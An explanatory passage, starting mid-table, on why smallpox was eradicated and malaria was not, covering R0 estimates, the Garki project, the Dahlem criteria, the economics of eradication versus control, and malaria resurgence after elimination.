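|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, low estimate | 3.5 | 71% | 1 in 3.5 |
| Smallpox, high estimate | 6.9 | 86% | 1 in 7 |
| Malaria, lower quartile | 30 | 96.7% | 1 in 30 |
| Malaria, median | 115 | 99.1% | 1 in 115 |
| Malaria, upper quartile | 815 | 99.9% | 1 in 815 |

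These shares assume perfect protection for people chosen at random. A programme would need to protect far fewer people if it started with those bitten most, but it would first have to find out who they were. In simulations of small communities by Smith and colleagues, protecting about 20 per cent of people in this way was enough where R0 was 50, and protecting half was enough where it was 2,000. The same simulations suggest that indoor spraying or insecticide-treated bed nets alone could not stop transmission at the median R0, even if they reached everybody.

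The estimates assume that malaria in each place is in a steady state and that *c* and *S* are the same in all 121 populations. The values of *b*/*r* and *α* come from studies of children under 15. The method also assumes that mosquitoes pick up parasites in proportion to the share of people who test positive, although immunity can make an infected person less infectious. When Smith and colleagues corrected for immunity and uneven biting, the median fell to 86 and the estimates spread more widely, from below 1 to nearly 11,000. The median is fairly stable, but the estimate for any one village could be far from the true value.

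Evidence from Papua New Guinea raises a more serious doubt. People around the town of Madang receive about 150 infectious bites a year, which implies an R0 above 500 by this method. Other researchers estimated R0 there from the ages at which people acquire antibodies to malaria, and got about 7, the same as for smallpox. Nobody has resolved the discrepancy. One suggestion is that malaria consists of many strains, each spreading much less than all of them together. If 7 were right, protecting 86 per cent of people would be enough to stop sustained transmission.

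Despite its high R0, malaria spreads more slowly from day to day than smallpox did. One generation of malaria infections takes more than 200 days. Smallpox took about 16 days from one patient's fever to the next patient's, so it could pass through 12 generations in the same time. With an R0 of 5 and nobody immune, one smallpox case could in theory lead to more than 200 million over that period. A malaria programme therefore has more time to respond, but it has to reduce transmission by much more to end the disease.

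### The Garki project

By the late 1960s, spraying trials in the West African savanna had repeatedly failed to stop malaria. Nobody knew whether the teams had worked badly or the method could not succeed there. In 1969, WHO and the Nigerian government started a research project in Garki, a rural district in northern Nigeria, to find out. They paid for better materials and closer supervision than an ordinary programme could afford. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) reports the results.

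The researchers spent 18 months measuring malaria before they intervened. From April 1972 to October 1973, teams then treated 164 villages in one of three ways:

- In 104 villages with about 33,000 people, they sprayed houses with propoxur, probably the most effective insecticide available, every two months before and during the rains.
- In 54 villages with about 14,000 people, they sprayed in the same way and also offered everybody a combination of two antimalarial drugs, sulfalene and pyrimethamine, every ten weeks.
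- In six villages with about 1,800 people, they sprayed and gave the drugs every two weeks in the wet season and every ten weeks in the dry season. They also treated some of the water where mosquitoes bred.

Other villages received no treatment and served as a comparison. The researchers followed eight groups of villages closely. They ranked the groups by number of mosquitoes and assigned each treatment to one group from the upper half and one from the lower, so that no treatment was tested only where mosquitoes were few. On average, 85 per cent of people took the drugs in each round. The teams did not give drugs to babies until their first infection, because a newly infected baby was good evidence that transmission was continuing.

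In the wet season of 1971, before treatment, about 60 per cent of people in the comparison villages had *P. falciparum* in their blood, and the rates in the other groups were similar. The table gives the averages for the two wet seasons with treatment.

| Treatment | Infected in 1972 | Infected in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Spraying | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Spraying, and drugs every ten weeks | 10.4% | 16.5% |
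| Spraying, and drugs every two weeks in the wet season | 2.4% | 4.2% |

In Garki, spraying alone cut the mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria by about 90 per cent, yet the share of people infected fell by only about a quarter. This was because transmission had started at roughly a thousand times the level malaria needed to persist, so a tenfold cut still left it at about a hundred times that level. If R0 had been about 7, as in the low estimate from Papua New Guinea, a tenfold cut should have been more than enough. Garki is a different place, but its results make such a low figure hard to believe for the most malarious parts of Africa.

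When people took drugs every two weeks, the share infected stayed between 1 and 5 per cent. That is a very good result for a control programme, and infant deaths fell, but transmission never stopped for long. Babies still caught malaria, and most of the people found infected had taken their drugs in the previous round, which suggests that they had since been reinfected.

Because the work was so thorough, Molineaux and Gramiccia could rule out the usual excuses:

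- **Poor spraying.** Coverage was as nearly complete as possible, and the walls were still killing mosquitoes at the start of the third wet season after the last round.
- **Resistance.** The insecticide killed the mosquitoes that touched it, and the drugs cleared the local parasites.
- **Arrivals from outside.** Spraying worked no better in villages far from the untreated area than in villages near it. Infected travellers added some cases, but local transmission would almost certainly have continued without them.

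The researchers concluded that too many of the mosquitoes rested outdoors, where the insecticide could not reach them. Spraying worked better in some villages than in others, and this variation matched differences in the mosquitoes' chromosomes, so the tendency to rest outdoors was probably partly inherited. Drugs did not stop the remaining transmission because the same people often missed each round of treatment, and those few people remained a source of parasites for a very large number of mosquitoes.

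By the first wet season after the Garki project stopped, *P. falciparum* had returned to its level in the untreated villages. Among people older than about ten, it rose above that level for a while, which suggests that they had lost some immunity, although the researchers found no corresponding increase in fevers. *Measuring changes in transmission of neglected tropical diseases, malaria, and enteric pathogens* later reanalysed the children's antibody levels and found the same fall and rise.

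The trial lasted only eighteen months, and in one sprayed village with less transmission, infections were probably still falling at the end. But in the villages that also received drugs, the share of people infected had already settled into a seasonal pattern, and continuing the same measures would probably not have ended transmission. Molineaux and Gramiccia advised against both spraying and mass treatment in the rural savanna. They recommended making chloroquine available in every village, to save lives without trying to stop transmission.

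Their verdict applied to the tools of the 1970s and to very intense transmission. *A multiphase program for malaria elimination in southern Mozambique (the Magude project)* describes a later attempt that combined spraying, long-lasting insecticidal nets, mass treatment and better surveillance in one district. The share of people with parasites fell by 84.7 per cent, and the programme seems to have come close to interrupting transmission, but it did not eliminate malaria from the district.

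### Biology or management?

The best evidence that management mattered comes from the smallpox campaign. Progress was slow in 1959–1966, but the disease disappeared in 1967–1977. The virus was the same in both periods, while the money, staff, supervision and vaccine quality changed. Management also mattered in Sri Lanka, where malaria returned although elimination was biologically possible.

Smallpox could disappear under mediocre management. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, good vaccine and the bifurcated needle had a remarkable effect even in countries that could not run fully satisfactory programmes. By the end of 1971, only three countries in eastern and southern Africa still had the disease. In Garki, by contrast, a well-run, heavily supervised operation failed to stop malaria in an area of only about 50,000 people.

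A higher R0 leaves an eradication programme less margin for error. Suppose a smallpox programme aims to make 90 per cent of people immune but achieves 81 per cent. If R0 is 5, R is 0.95 instead of 0.5, and the disease still dies out, though slowly. Now suppose a malaria programme aims to protect 99.5 per cent of people in a place where R0 is 115. If it misses that target by one percentage point, R is 1.7 instead of 0.6, and malaria persists.

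Breman and colleagues put more weight on a management decision, the neglect of research. They argue that the malaria campaign could not respond to resistance because it had no strong research programme and no flexible organisation. This criticism is fair, but when WHO did pay for first-rate research in Garki, the researchers found out exactly what the obstacle was and still had no affordable way round it. Research begun in 1955 might have produced better tools by 1969, or it might only have shown sooner that the existing ones would fail in the savanna.

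According to Cohen, Henderson believed that even a good manager could not repeat the success against smallpox with the tools available for malaria. Cohen is less certain, and points out that nobody knew smallpox eradication was feasible until it was done. Still, good management cannot change the fact that the smallpox vaccine protects people for years, while the tools against malaria wear off.

The evidence suggests that biology ruled out eradicating malaria in the 1960s, since no means then available could stop it in much of Africa. Management explains much of what happened elsewhere, including why some countries kept their gains and others lost them. But smallpox had both the easier biology and the more adaptable programme, so we cannot tell from these two diseases alone how much biology and management each contributed.

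### Four other campaigns

Yellow fever had a visible form, and survivors were immune for life. In the early twentieth century the Rockefeller Foundation tried to eradicate it by attacking the mosquito that carried it in cities, and cleared many cities. In the 1930s investigators in South America found that the virus also circulated among forest monkeys, so it could always return. A vaccine developed later that decade gave people long-lasting protection, but nobody can vaccinate the monkeys. The campaign was famous for its discipline, but it failed because the virus had an animal host.

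Rinderpest, a deadly cattle virus, had almost all the features that made smallpox eradicable. Animals that recovered were immune and did not become carriers, and one dose of vaccine gave lasting protection. Buffalo and other wild animals also caught the virus, but apparently could not keep it going without cattle, so vaccinating the herds was enough. The world has been officially free of rinderpest since 2011.

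Polio is the most informative comparison, because veterans of the smallpox campaign helped launch the effort to eradicate it. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) names Foege and Ciro de Quadros among the three people whose advocacy did most to start the programme in 1988. The programme aimed to eradicate polio by 2000. At times it has taken up to a quarter of WHO's budget, about the same share as the malaria campaign once had. Paralytic cases fell from about 350,000 a year in 125 countries to 140 in two countries in 2020, and two of the three types of wild virus have been eradicated.

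The last type has survived for decades past that deadline. Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, reports 52 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan. Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and its health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had reported ten by late November, so the two countries had already matched the 2025 total.

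The main biological difference between polio and smallpox is that people can spread polio without symptoms. Because so few infections cause paralysis, the virus has already spread widely by the time a team responds to the first case. Polio vaccination also leaves no scar to show who has had it, so programmes vaccinate every child repeatedly. Pakistan's next campaign, planned for December 2026, is to reach more than 45 million children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). In the last years of smallpox, by contrast, teams could concentrate on the villages around known cases.

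The live, weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can also occasionally regain its power to paralyse and spread among unvaccinated people. In 2019 such viruses caused 318 cases in 17 countries.

Politics has contributed to polio's survival. Insurgents have banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled, and González-Silva and Rabinovich link these bans, together with the Covid-19 pandemic, to the rise in polio cases by 2020. But the smallpox programme also worked through civil wars, in Nigeria, Ethiopia and elsewhere. It could recover from a period without access because any surviving outbreak would be visible, whereas polio can spread for months in an area vaccinators cannot enter before anyone knows.

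Guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in pond water, has no vaccine and no effective drug, and people can catch it repeatedly. Yet it has come closer to eradication than malaria ever has, falling from about 3.5 million cases a year in the mid-1980s to fewer than 20 a year from 2021 to 2024. Cases are easy to recognize because the worm emerges through the skin about a year after infection. Health workers achieved the decline almost entirely by searching for cases, teaching people to strain their drinking water through cheap filters, and persuading patients to keep their sores out of ponds. This is the strongest evidence for the importance of management. The remaining difficulty is again biological, because the worm turned out to infect dogs, above all in Chad.

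Four more diseases are still a small sample, and not a random one, because campaigners pick diseases that look easy to eradicate and later programmes learned from earlier ones. Even so, the pattern fits the biological explanation better than the managerial one. Both eradicated diseases had a vaccine with lasting effect and no long-term carriers. Experienced managers have brought polio and Guinea worm very close to zero, but symptomless polio infections and an unexpected animal host for Guinea worm have each added decades to the work.

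### The Dahlem criteria

The Dahlem Workshop of 1997 had most of this history to draw on when it asked what makes a disease eradicable. Dowdle gives its three main indicators:

1. An effective intervention is available that interrupts transmission.
2. Practical tests can detect infection at any level that could lead to transmission.
3. Humans are essential to the agent's life cycle, and it has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

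Only the first is strictly necessary. If no available measure can hold R below 1 wherever the disease occurs, the disease will persist somewhere and spread again from there. Dowdle warns that success in one region does not show that a measure will work everywhere, because good sanitation and health services may make elimination possible in one place and not in another. DDT held R below 1 in Italy but not in the savanna.

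An infection can die out without testing, as smallpox did in many countries that had vaccinated widely but had no special system for finding cases. But the aim of eradication is to stop control measures, and a programme can't do that safely unless it can detect the last infections. Health workers could recognise smallpox largely by sight. To find malaria, they had to take blood from people who felt well, and even then they could not detect *P. vivax* in the liver. In 2011, Breman and colleagues still listed a test for these hidden infections among the needs of a new campaign.

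A disease is easier to eradicate if it has no other host, but this is not essential. Dowdle calls a separate reservoir "not an absolute barrier" as long as the programme has tools that work on it. Vaccinating cattle protected wild buffalo from rinderpest, but there was no similar way to stop yellow fever in forest monkeys. An animal host therefore prevents eradication only when it makes the first criterion impossible to meet.

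Lasting immunity and a visible rash both helped greatly against smallpox, but neither is on the list. Guinea worm has come close to eradication without lasting immunity, and polio without reliable visible signs. Dowdle adds political conditions, above all commitment from beginning to end. These are necessary in practice because somebody has to pay for the final years, when few people are still falling ill. In 1955 the malaria campaign had that commitment, at least for a time, and malaria met the third criterion almost as well as smallpox did, but there was no intervention that could stop transmission in tropical Africa.

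## When does eradication pay better than permanent control?

Controlling a disease indefinitely can be cheaper than eradicating it, even when the tools for eradication exist. Eradication pays better when control would cost a great deal for a very long time and the campaign has a good enough chance of reaching zero cases everywhere. A campaign that cuts cases by 99 per cent still prevents a lot of illness, but countries then have to keep up their control measures, so they miss nearly all of the extra benefit of eradication.

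### The dividend from stopping

In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett treats eradication as an investment. It costs more than control during the campaign, then pays a "dividend" because nobody has to pay for vaccination again.

A disease with an R0 of 5 has an immunity threshold of 80 per cent. A world that holds immunity at 79 per cent buys nearly as much vaccine each year as one that holds it at 81 per cent, but it still has some cases and must keep buying vaccine for ever, while the world at 81 per cent can eventually stop. Barrett concludes that where eradication is feasible, very high control is never the best policy, and society does better with either fairly modest control or eradication. The best candidates for eradication are therefore diseases that rich countries have already eliminated at home, since those countries are paying for high control indefinitely.

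This argument assumes that a funded campaign will succeed. When success is doubtful, permanent high control may be the best policy, depending on the odds.

### A rule for choosing

Let *V* be the present value of control costs and remaining harm if the disease stays under control, counted from the year when a successful campaign would let control measures stop. Let *K* be the campaign's cost on top of ordinary control, *p* its chance of success (earlier, *p* stood for the immune share of a population), and *L* the added loss if it fails.

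- Staying with control costs *V*.
- A successful campaign costs *K*.
- A failed campaign costs *K* + *V* + *L*, because control has to continue and the failure does damage of its own.

The expected cost of trying is therefore *K* + (1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*). This is less than *V* when

*pV* > *K* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*K* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

Suppose that *V* is 2,000, *K* is 600 and *L* is 400, all in millions of dollars. The break-even chance of success is 1,000/2,400, or about 42 per cent. The campaign gains 200 on average if the chance is 50 per cent, and loses 280 if it is 30 per cent. Planners who left out *L* would put the break-even point at 30 per cent, and might launch a campaign with a 35 per cent chance of success, which would lose 160 on average.

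*L* is the hardest of the four to estimate, and it can be negative, because a failed campaign may leave better control than there was before.

### How discounting changes the answer

Most of the dividend arrives in the distant future, so its present value depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which planners mark down later costs and benefits. If control and the remaining harm cost *A* a year for ever and the discount rate is *r*, then *V* = *A*/*r*. In the example, *V* is 2,000, which corresponds to an *A* of 60 at a rate of 3 per cent. The table keeps *K* and *L* fixed and changes only the rate.

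| Discount rate | *V* | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 16% |
| 3% | 2,000 | 42% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 63% |
| 10% | 600 | 100% |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a campaign that is certain to succeed only breaks even. Delay also raises the chance of success needed to break even. At 3 per cent, if the savings begin ten years later than planned, *V* drops to about 1,490 and the break-even chance rises to 53 per cent. With a delay of 30 years, it rises to 82 per cent.

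Poor countries often have good reason to discount the future heavily. India's health planners, for example, faced emergencies and competing demands for money, according to Larry Brilliant's study of the Indian smallpox programme, which Miller, Barrett and Henderson quote in *Control and Eradication*. Eradication would eventually free the $3 million a year that India was spending on smallpox, but until then it would use scarce staff and funds that other health programmes needed.

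Starting early can also lower *K*. When a disease has just emerged, a campaign has fewer people to vaccinate, so eradication may be worth attempting then but not once the disease is established. Barrett, writing soon after the 2003 SARS outbreak, thought this was a reason to act quickly against the disease.

### What smallpox cost and what it saved

According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the world spent about $298 million on eradicating smallpox in 1967–1979. About $200 million of this came from the countries where the disease was endemic, and $98 million came from international sources. The same chapter puts the cost of smallpox to the world in 1967 at more than $1,350 million. About $1,000 million of that fell on developing countries, mainly through deaths, and $350 million on industrialised countries, mainly through vaccination.

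At a discount rate of 3 per cent, saving $1,350 million a year for ever is worth $45 billion. If a failed campaign would have done no added damage, a 0.7 per cent chance of success was enough to justify the spending, or 1 per cent if the savings began only in 1980. Even if failure would have cost a further $10 billion, the break-even chance was only 19 per cent.

Published benefit–cost ratios for smallpox vary because researchers count different costs. Barrett gets 450 to 1 by dividing the $45 billion by international spending alone, reasoning that this was the extra cost of eradication above control. Miller and colleagues use the same method with a slightly higher annual burden and get 483 to 1, or 159 to 1 when they include what the endemic countries spent. Barrett's earlier paper, *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), gives about 90 to 1, based on the same official history.

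The data behind all these ratios are thin. The only study of patient care and lost output in a developing country came from India, and Fenner and colleagues scaled it up to the rest of the developing world. It valued each death at about $825, the person's expected lifetime income minus expected consumption. On this basis India lost about $722 million a year, but Brilliant put the annual benefit of eradication to India at $150 million. The only comprehensive study of an industrialised country found a cost of about 75 cents per person in the United States in 1968, and Fenner and colleagues assumed 25 cents for other industrialised countries. Their estimate of $50 million a year for vaccination in developing countries also looks too high, since the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the endemic countries' actual spending at about $10 million.

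A more basic problem is that using the 1967 burden for every later year assumes smallpox would have stayed that bad without eradication. But the disease had been retreating for decades, and better vaccine alone would have reduced it further. Miller and colleagues say that the proper comparison is with the best achievable control, which would make *V* smaller. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out grief, disfigurement, and the care of people whom smallpox had blinded, all of which would make *V* larger.

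None of this changes the conclusion. The American study is the best documented part of the estimate. In 1968 the United States, which had no smallpox, spent $92.8 million on 14 million vaccinations. Complications from the vaccine killed nine people. With lost working time, border checks and delays to ships, the total came to $150 million. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, permanently ending these costs was worth $5 billion to the United States alone, about 17 times what the whole world spent on the campaign.

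### What the malaria campaign cost

Malaria cost far more to fight than smallpox. Miller and colleagues put spending on the malaria eradication effort at more than $2 billion. Henderson and Klepac put it at more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, roughly eight times the smallpox total. WHO recruited 500 to 600 specialists to direct the malaria work, while its smallpox staff grew from about 50 in 1967 to just over 100. The spending totals cover different years, so the comparison is rough.

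The rule explains why a large budget could not make up for the lack of a method that worked in much of tropical Africa. The present value of avoiding future malaria, *V*, was enormous, but if *p* is close to zero, so is *pV*. The campaign may still have been well worth its cost as a control programme, but its gains lasted only where countries kept paying to protect them.

### Why the last cases cost most

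As vaccination spreads, each further person costs more to reach, because the people still unvaccinated tend to live in remote places, move around or have no home. Each further vaccination also prevents fewer infections, since the disease has become rare. Surveillance gets more expensive too. Miller and colleagues point out that it has to become more sensitive as cases disappear, which produces more false alarms. Laboratories tested thousands of samples from suspected smallpox patients to confirm that the disease was gone, and tens of thousands of stool samples for polio.

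Spending at the end of a campaign can prevent few cases and still be necessary for eradication. In the worked example, the last 100 million might prevent only a few hundred infections in the year it is spent, but without it the campaign fails and the world goes on paying the 2,000. A government that judges the spending only by this year's cases will always find a better use for the money.

Individuals have a similar reason to lose interest. Klepac and colleagues note that once infection becomes unlikely, people may worry more about the vaccine's side effects than about the disease. Those who refuse vaccination then make up a growing share of the people who can still catch the disease.

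Rising costs also weaken Barrett's 2003 finding that a higher R0 strengthens the case for eradication. Epidemiologists usually think that diseases with a low R0 are the best candidates. In Barrett's model, a higher R0 increases both the share of people to vaccinate and the harm that eradication would prevent, and the second effect is larger. But the model assumes a perfect vaccine and the same cost for every person vaccinated. If vaccinating the last few per cent of people costs many times more than vaccinating the first few, a high R0 can easily make eradication a worse investment.

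### One country can undo everyone's success

Economists call eradication a weakest-link problem, because a disease can spread back from any country that fails to eliminate it. By 2004 the polio programme had spent more than $3 billion over 16 years. Then leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused to take part in a national vaccination day, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. The European Union declined to pay for the programme in Nigeria because it expected the money to be wasted. Polio spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and health services had to run special vaccination programmes in areas with more than 300 million people.

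Whether every country will want to finish depends on how the costs and benefits fall. Barrett distinguishes four situations.

| Costs and benefits | What countries do if left alone | What eradication would need |
|---|---|---|
| The world as a whole would lose by eradicating the disease | Control it | Nothing would justify it |
| Each country gains from eliminating it, whatever others do | Eliminate it | No agreement |
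| Each country gains from eliminating it only if all the others do | All control it, or all eliminate it | Assurance that the others will finish |
| The world gains, but the last country would lose by eliminating it | The last country keeps the disease | Enforcement, or payment to the last country |

*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* (2015) considers the situations in the bottom two rows the most likely. To see how the one in the bottom row arises, suppose that eradication would save each of 100 countries $20 million, and that the last country with the disease would have to spend $50 million to eliminate it. Doing so would leave that country $30 million worse off, while the other 99 would gain $1,980 million between them. The country is also already better off than before, because it imports fewer infections now that the others have eliminated the disease.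 WHO cannot force it to act, but the other countries could cover its $30 million loss and still be far better off.

Ethiopia was in a similar position during the smallpox campaign, because famine was a much bigger problem there than a mild form of smallpox. India, by contrast, would have gained from eliminating smallpox even if no other country did. It decided to try a month after the World Health Assembly's vote in 1959, but it lacked the organisation to succeed, so it needed help rather than enforcement.

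Eradication attracts help from rich countries more easily than control does. A rich country that has eliminated measles gets little back from paying for measles control abroad, but if the aim is eradication, it can expect to stop vaccinating its own children against measles one day. Control in one country can even discourage effort in others, since they have less reason to vaccinate when they import fewer infections.

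### Why donors held back

The United States stood to gain about $5 billion from the end of smallpox, while all international assistance for eradication came to about $100 million. The United States could have paid all of this itself and still made a return of 50 to 1. In theory, free-riding should not have been a problem, because at least one country had a strong reason to pay regardless of what others did. Yet in the first seven years of the Intensified Programme, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that success was not inevitable, despite what theory suggests.

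Barrett suggests that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute, or because it thought that countries sharing the benefit ought to share the cost. His other explanation is that the gain to each rich country, though large, was spread thinly over the whole population, so nobody opposed eradication but nobody lobbied hard for it.

Fenner and colleagues add more practical reasons for the shortage of money. Donors planned in blocks of three to five years, and most governments and agencies lost interest after five or six. WHO expected voluntary contributions to provide two-thirds of the international money, but employed no full-time professional fundraisers. Poor fundraising, which a theory of rational states leaves out, therefore caused some of the shortage.

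### The cost of a failed campaign

The malaria campaign's failure made smallpox eradication harder to fund. Several aid agencies adopted a policy against funding another eradication effort, and some began to doubt any programme directed at a single disease. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, these views lasted throughout the smallpox programme, "often to its detriment". They help explain the narrow vote on the smallpox budget in 1966.

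Malaria was not the only reason for the shortage of money for smallpox. In the early 1960s, before donors had given up on malaria, the two programmes competed for money, and WHO was already spending only about $500,000 a year on smallpox. But Barrett points out that contributions stayed small even after the programme had shown that smallpox eradication was feasible, when the comparison with malaria should have mattered much less.

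Still, even a modest effect would have been very expensive. By the official estimate, eradicating smallpox was worth roughly $45 billion. If the failure against malaria cut the chance of eradicating smallpox by 10 percentage points, the expected loss was $4.5 billion, more than the entire malaria campaign cost. Nobody has measured the effect, but a planner who counts only the money and illness within one programme will set *L* too low.

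A campaign can do this kind of damage just by running late. According to *Challenges to global measles eradication*, the polio campaign's missed deadlines and cost overruns have discouraged donors from fully backing measles eradication, although measles would be cheaper to eradicate and is in some ways an easier target.

Eradication campaigns are also hard to abandon. Henderson observed that the penalty for failure seems to grow as countries invest more. Barrett replies that past spending is irrelevant and only the remaining costs and benefits count. That is correct, but following this rule can keep a campaign going for a very long time. Suppose the campaign in the example has used up its 600 without success, and its managers believe another 300 would give them an even chance. By this rule they should continue, since 1,000 is more than 300 + 200. If they fail again and still believe the same,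 they should continue again. But if their real chance each time is only one in five, every round loses money on average, because 400 is less than 300 + 320. The polio programme had extended its target date five times by 2013. Each extension may have been justified when the managers made it, but a record of missed targets is evidence that their estimates of *p* were too high.

### Do eradication campaigns drain basic health services?

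Many public health officials objected to eradication because a campaign against one disease takes staff and money from the clinics that treat all the others. The malaria campaign gave them good evidence. The directors of its separate national services reported to the head of state rather than to the health ministry. Their staff usually earned somewhat more than other health workers, so the campaign attracted some of the best people. Henderson, who spent his career defending smallpox eradication, agreed that this had held back health services in the countries concerned.

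The smallpox programme's leaders replied that a campaign can be organised differently. Theirs worked through the existing health services and trained many thousands of health workers, giving some of them the only supervision they got in the field. In many countries its teams also gave vaccines against measles, tuberculosis and yellow fever. The campaign provided the base for WHO's Expanded Programme on Immunization, which began in 1974 and extended routine vaccination to other childhood diseases.

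They also argued that ordinary clinics could not have done the work. Clinic staff served the people who came to them and seldom went out to find others. A supervisor could check 10 to 25 vaccination teams much more easily than 100 to 250 health centres, many of which kept opened vaccine for days, although the rule was to use it within one day. And politicians who would not pay for better health services would pay to get rid of a named disease. Henderson later called this last argument a weak excuse for public health staff who had failed to make their case.

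The defence comes largely from people who ran the smallpox programme. Miller and colleagues, who include Henderson, describe the wider evidence as mixed. Some vaccination campaigns have harmed primary care and may have raised its costs. In some very poor countries, the polio programme gave children polio vaccine but not timely measles vaccine, which would have prevented many more deaths. This harm belongs in *K*, along with the salaries and the vaccine. Brilliant's estimate for smallpox in India included the cost of taking health workers from other programmes. The campaign still came to about $17 million a year, against estimated benefits of $150 million a year.

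## How long do control and elimination last, and should malaria eradication be tried again?

Suppressed malaria often comes back within a year or two after control measures end. Most countries that eliminated it have stayed free of it, even though travellers keep bringing parasites in. Elimination therefore seems to last longer than very good control, but this may not hold in the African countries where most cases now occur, because the countries that eliminated malaria were mostly richer and had less of it to begin with. Tropical Africa also still lacks tools that could stop transmission everywhere, and without them a new worldwide campaign with a fixed deadline would probably fail.

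### Two rebounds in Uganda

Between 2007 and 2009, Uganda began spraying houses in ten northern districts where malaria was very common. In 2014 the programme moved its teams to other districts. By June 2015 all ten had an epidemic, according to *Malaria incidence among children less than 5 years* (Okullo, Matovu and colleagues, 2017).

Namuganga, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of stopping and starting indoor residual spraying on malaria burden*, followed cases at health centres in the area. Cases began to rise four or five months after the last round of spraying. From the tenth month they were more than five times as high as during the spraying, although about nine in ten Ugandan households owned an insecticide-treated bed net. A single new round in 2017 cut cases more than fivefold, but after 23 months they had returned to their earlier level. In five districts that sprayed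 continuously, cases were 85 per cent lower in the fourth and fifth years. These before-and-after comparisons of people who came to a clinic can't rule out other causes. But malaria in the north rose after spraying stopped, fell when it resumed and rose again after it stopped, which makes another cause less likely.

Malaria can also rebound while spraying continues. In Tororo, in eastern Uganda, each person used to receive about 310 infectious bites a year. Bed nets and five years of spraying reduced transmission 500-fold. In 2020 the programme switched to clothianidin-based insecticides. *Dramatic resurgence of malaria after 7 years of intensive vector control interventions* (Kamya, Nankabirwa and colleagues, 2024) reports the cases at one health centre.

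| Period | Insecticide on the walls | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | None | 419 |
| 2019–2020 | Actellic, an organophosphate | 56 |
| 2022–2023 | Clothianidin, third year | 1,591 |
| September 2023 | Actellic again | 155 |

During the resurgence, *Anopheles funestus* replaced *A. gambiae* as the main carrier. In tests on mosquitoes from a nearby district, *A. funestus* tolerated clothianidin well, but Actellic killed it. In neighbouring Busia, where nobody had ever sprayed, malaria did not change significantly over the same three years. At its peak, malaria in Tororo was nearly four times as common as before the first spraying, so years of excellent control had apparently not lowered R0.

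Children who take preventive drugs each rainy season catch less malaria, but they also acquire less immunity and may fall ill more often once they stop taking the drugs. Greenwood and colleagues call this rebound "delayed malaria". In Burkina Faso and Mali, children who had taken the drugs for one season had about 10 per cent more attacks the following year than other children. The drugs had prevented far more attacks than that, so the risk of delayed malaria justifies monitoring these children but not withholding the drugs.

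### The countries that stayed free of malaria

In *A sticky situation* (2013), Smith, Cohen and colleagues checked 99 countries whose elimination programmes had either succeeded or failed against the 2012 review of resurgences. Of the 49 that had failed to eliminate malaria, 36 later had a resurgence. Of the 50 that had succeeded, only four did, and two of those have since eliminated it again. Most of the 50 still have mosquitoes that can carry malaria, and few keep up large-scale measures against them. Sri Lanka, by contrast, had not eliminated malaria before its great epidemic, though it had got down to six locally acquired cases in a year.

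Thirty of the successful countries had records of where their later infections came from. Together they listed 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 that people had caught locally. If each case leads to R others, then *I* imported cases lead to

*I* × (R + R² + R³ + …) = *I* × R/(1 − R)

local ones. Solving for R gives

R = local/(imported + local) = 4,993/254,243 ≈ 0.02.

It therefore took about 50 cases to produce one more. (Smith and colleagues get a higher average across countries and years, 0.04 new cases per case, because a few large outbreaks pull it up.) When malaria was endemic in these countries, R0 must have been above 1, so transmission has fallen at least 50-fold. Spraying cannot explain this, because most of the spraying had ended.

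### Why elimination might hold

Perhaps these countries would have kept malaria out anyway. At the time of their programmes, their average income per person was $7,598, against $2,069 in the countries that failed. They had three times as many doctors per person, and a smaller share of their people carried malaria parasites in 1900. Window screens, paved roads and the move to cities all reduce mosquito bites, even when they aren't intended to control malaria.

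Wealth predicts which countries eliminated malaria better than it predicts which ones kept it out. Once Smith and colleagues accounted for whether a country had eliminated malaria, income, the supply of doctors and the historical parasite rate did not clearly predict a resurgence. Fourteen countries stayed free of malaria while poorer than South Korea, the poorest country where malaria returned after elimination. But with only four resurgences among the countries that had eliminated malaria, Smith and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect of wealth.

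Another explanation is that elimination makes treatment more effective at stopping transmission. Where malaria is common, many infected adults feel well, never see a doctor, and can infect mosquitoes on and off for six to eight months. After many years without malaria, hardly anybody is immune, so most people who catch it fall ill. With *P. falciparum*, fever usually starts around the tenth day, while the forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes need about 12 days to mature. A patient who gets effective drugs at once may therefore infect very few mosquitoes. (*P. vivax* is harder to stop this way, because it becomes infectious sooner and can relapse.)

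As a result, the same place can have two stable states, one with malaria and one without. Suppose R0 is 5 when nobody gets treatment, and treated patients infect no mosquitoes. Where malaria is endemic, clinics treat only 20 per cent of infections. The other 80 per cent still spread malaria, so R starts at 5 × 0.8 = 4 and malaria persists. Where malaria has long been absent, clinics treat 90 per cent of infections, so R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and imported cases die out.

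| R0 without treatment | If malaria is already endemic | If malaria has long been absent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Dies out | Stays away |
| 1.25 to 10 | Persists | Stays away |
| Above 10 | Persists | Returns with imported cases |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on how long control lasted. If a programme pushes malaria down for a few years and then stops, malaria will return, because many adults are still immune enough to carry parasites without noticing. If the programme continues until that immunity has faded, it can stop safely. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the same place could end up free of malaria after eight years of control but not after five.

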